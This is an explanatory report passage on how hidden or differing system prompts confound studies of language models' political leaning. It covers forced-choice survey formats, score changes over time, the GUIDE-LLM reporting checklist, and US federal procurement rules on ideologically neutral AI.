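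The forced-choice instruction is part of that format. When Röttger and colleagues showed the statements and options without an instruction to pick one, three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers and the fourth gave one. In a sample of invalid answers from all ten models they tested, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion and 63% argued for both sides. A finding that GPT-3.5 leans left therefore describes the options it picked when the prompt required it to choose.

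Researchers sometimes support the claim that a model sits on one side of the political centre by noting that the result holds across questionnaires. Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political tests in 2023, and 14 of them placed it on the left. Bernardelle and colleagues cite his 2024 study of 24 models to support a similar point. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one questionnaire. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the system prompt, because the same hidden prompt could have preceded all 15 questionnaires and moved every score to the left.

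**Changes over time.** Unknown prompts are the biggest problem for claims that a model has changed, because either of the two scores being compared may have one. In the table, GPT-3.5 scores −7 on the economic axis in January 2023 and −3 in October, but the tests were run differently. Hartmann's team typed into the ChatGPT product, while Fujimoto and Takemoto tested gpt-3.5-turbo with a different instruction and repeated each prompt 20 times. The difference may therefore not mean that ChatGPT moved four points toward the centre in nine months. Rozado's result from February 2024 was −5, further from the centre again. The months are also publication dates, which can come long after the tests.

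The difference between an old and a new score combines changes in the model, in the prompt, and in how the model responds to the prompt. Readers can't separate these if a study reports only the two scores. Faulborn and colleagues add that companies may alter closed models without documenting it, so a model can change while its name stays the same. To show credibly that a model has changed, a study needs to use and report the same prompt on both dates. Preferably, it would also test an open-weight model as a control, because a shift in that model's score would mean the test had changed.

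### Reporting checklists

Journals and research groups have begun to ask for this information. The most relevant effort is GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural and social scientists who study language models or use them as tools. In *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, July 2026), Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues explain that the same model can behave differently through an API and a web interface, partly because of system prompts, and that researchers often don't record or report differences in prompts.

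Experts chose the checklist's items in two rounds. In the first, 68 experts rated possible items. In the second, 80 experts voted to include or exclude each one, and an item needed more than two thirds of the votes to pass. The fourteen items that passed include the exact version of the model and the date of access, whether the researchers used an API, a web interface or a local copy, whether the model had a persistent memory, the exact prompts, and "System-wide instructions (if any)". The experts therefore treated the system prompt as separate from "the prompt", a distinction that reviewers did not require in most older studies of political leaning.

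For that item, the *GUIDE-LLM* template gives "You are a helpful assistant." as an example of a system-level instruction and says that such instructions are often not directly visible but can be accessed through the API. That is true of an instruction the researcher wrote, but not necessarily of text the company adds. A researcher who answers "none" could mean that they sent no system prompt, that they checked the finished text and found none, or that they never thought about it. The item would be better if it asked what the researcher wrote, what the software added, and whether the company could have added anything else.

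The checklist also doesn't require researchers to test a second system prompt. Comparisons with other models or methods and the reasons for a prompt's design didn't get enough votes and are listed as optional. Feuerriegel and colleagues say the checklist is meant to improve transparency, not to prescribe how researchers use models. That is a sensible limit for a reporting standard, but a researcher could complete all fourteen items and still publish a result that depends on a single sentence in the system prompt.

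It is too early to measure the checklist's effect. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (October 2026) includes it as an appendix, so at least some researchers have started to use it.

Other fields have similar rules. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) require researchers to publish all their prompts and say whether they reused them across models. Researchers should also describe how they hosted or accessed the model. The rule about reuse is especially useful for rankings of models. *TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for research on public administration, also requires authors to report their full prompts. It warns that authors who disclose a model's bias or potential harms can hurt their paper in peer review. An author who finds that a model's political score halves under a different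 prompt faces much the same problem.

Software could make omissions less likely. Ye and colleagues describe a framework by Schelb and colleagues that defines each experiment in a standardised configuration file. If such a file had a required field for the system prompt, researchers would have to enter the text or mark it as absent before running the experiment.

### US federal rules on "unbiased" AI

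Governments that buy language models have a similar interest in knowing how companies instruct the models. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The models should be truthful when users want facts or analysis, and they should be ideologically neutral, meaning they shouldn't build partisan judgements into their answers.

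The White House's budget office turned the order into purchasing rules that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), addressed to the heads of all executive departments and agencies. According to Lawfare, agencies must at least ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or system, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. This minimum does not include the system prompt, but for certain uses agencies may ask for more, including system prompts, safety filters, bias evaluations and any changes the vendor made to comply with state or foreign rules.

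Under the rules, an agency may thus request the system prompt in some cases, but the model itself has more protection. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies should avoid requirements that would force a vendor to reveal model weights (the parameters) or other sensitive technical data.

This division makes practical sense for judging neutrality because an official can read a system prompt in a few minutes and see whether it favours a side, but could learn little about a model's politics from its billions of parameters. Reading the prompt is not enough, however, because even nonpartisan wording can shift a model's answers. The Washington Post's five sentences contained nothing partisan, yet they more than doubled the share of GPT-5.5's answers that argued only for the left. To catch such effects, an agency would have to run its own questions with and without the prompt it intends to use.

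Like published scores, a vendor's bias evaluations apply to the system prompt used in testing, which may come from the vendor's own chat product. The results may not hold if an agency writes a different prompt for a benefits helpline, with a word limit and a reading level. An agency that asks for a bias evaluation should therefore also ask for the system prompt used in it.

Researchers outside government may gain little from these rules, because vendors give the documents to the agency, not the public. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists that deadline as passed. Agencies must apply the rules to new orders and, where practical, to existing contracts. National security systems are exempt, and the memo expires in December 2027.
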